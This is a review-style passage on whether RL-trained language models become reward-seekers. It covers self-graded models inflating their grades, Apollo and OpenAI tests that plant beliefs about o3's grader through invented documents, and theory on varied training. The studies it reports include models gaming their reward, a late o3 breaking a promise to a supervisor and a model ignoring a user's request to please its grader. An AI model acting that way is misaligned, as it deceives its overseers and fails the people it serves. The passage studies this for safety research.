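The models with control over their reward soon gave themselves very high grades. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its work was only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward came from outside, reward and quality were both about 0.20. On average, the models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the gap.

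Even that remainder may not all be overconfidence. Africa and Ting measured quality with ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much wording it shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so a model that gives it a fairly high grade may be right. The comparison between versions is more reliable because both used the same measure. Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where the answer is either right or wrong.

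Africa and Ting describe the result as wireheading, which is right in the sense that the models raised the reward signal without doing better work. But it doesn't show that the models aimed at reward. The training procedure makes any output more likely if an above-average reward follows it. When a high grade is the reward, the procedure strengthens the habit of giving high grades, even in a model that has no information about being in training. In terms of the earlier example, these models had already tried the pill, because some of their first grades were high.

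Mistral also learned to do the arithmetic with about 0.75 accuracy, although it inflated its grades. A planner that only maximised reward would have had no reason to get the arithmetic right.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Testing whether a model aims at reward requires changing what the model believes will be rewarded and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single training run, which was designed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some idea of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

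The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as facts. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test and give whatever answer it thinks the testers want. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

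In an early attempt, the documents described only one party's preference. The results were hard to interpret, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore always described two parties with opposing preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies favour the grader's preferred marks, the model is not merely trying to please users.

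They used three such choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European Union laws. The four parties form six pairs, and testing each pair with three styles in two directions required 36 trained copies for each stage of o3. They compared odds rather than percentages because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to change. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, as does a rise from 90% to about 93%.

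On average across 14 coding tests, later stages of o3 sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, while results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. This pattern could also appear if the model's preference for the grader stayed the same but later stages remembered the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the increase.

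In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
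|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had learned from any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing model seemed to favour the grader slightly. The method may therefore overstate how much a model favours its grader, though a constant error would not explain why the preference grew during training.

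These results are much better evidence of reward-seeking than inflated grades are, because the models' behaviour depended on what they believed about the grader. They still fall short of Turner's standard. When the late model broke its promise, it was also trying to complete its task, so it did not have to choose between the task and the reward. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, the model saw a note that the grader rewarded even ones, and it ignored the user's request. But the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

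The method also can't distinguish a model that wants a high grade for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from changing it. Sidgwick's tennis player is a similar case, because her love of winning might or might not serve her pleasure.

Not every model trained this way shows the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that the result for o3 may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, or on what kind.

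### When varied training favours reward-seeking

A possible explanation is that o3 was trained on a wide range of tasks. An agent trained only to put rubbish in a bin can do well by wanting rubbish in the bin. If it is also trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, that desire is useless for most of its tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards is useful for all of them.

Suppose a habit becomes 1% stronger each time it helps to earn a reward, and training lasts 1,000 rounds. A habit that suits only one task starts out 100 times as strong as the habit of thinking about reward, which helps on every task. If there is only one task, both habits grow equally and the ratio stays the same. If the rounds are divided equally between two tasks, the specialised habit grows for only 500 of them, and the habit of thinking about reward ends up about 1.4 times as strong as the specialised one.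 If the rounds are divided equally among ten tasks, it ends up about 77 times as strong.

*Physics of RL*, an online post, develops a fuller mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking can become dominant however unlikely it is at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

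A comment on *Physics of RL* notes that the prediction depends on whether a habit strengthened in one task carries over to others. If thinking about reward while solving a maze does nothing to encourage thinking about reward while writing a sonnet, training on varied tasks gives that habit no advantage. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that training can reward only the motives a model tries out. This is the problem of the untried pill, applied to ways of thinking instead of actions.

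Varied training would also favour other general habits. A model that tries to do what the user wants can do so in mazes and sonnets alike. It would score as well as a reward-seeker wherever the grader rewards what the user wants, and worse only where the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour. So varied training may explain why a model loses its narrow aims, but it would take grading errors to explain why it ends up seeking reward rather than trying to help.

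### Reward without pleasure

None of these studies uses "reward-seeking" to mean that a model enjoys its reward. Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, and a program could pass that test without feeling anything. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* says that it does not use "motivations" to mean felt desires. Even in animals, wanting a reward and liking it can occur separately.

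When the late version of o3 broke its promise, the researchers were testing it rather than training it, so it received no reward for doing what it believed a grader would approve of.

The size of a reward doesn't indicate how much pleasure the model feels either. Africa and Ting's training procedure compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones and changes the model according to the difference. If the experimenters added 100 to every reward, the average would soon rise by 100 too, and the model would then learn exactly as before. If the model got 0.95 in every round, the difference would shrink to zero and the reward would stop changing the model. Anyone who equates reward with pleasure would have to say that adding 100 makes the model much happier, though nothing in its later behaviour would show it.

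A model's own statements do not settle whether training has made it a reward-maximiser. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a language model, Qwen3.5-2B, chose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after answering questions that were mostly about itself. Before training, it always denied having feelings. After training, many versions claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering. But many of them had also started to answer "yes" to almost any question. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet one produced a model that claimed to feel bliss and another produced a model that praised its own answers as "a full Band 10/10".
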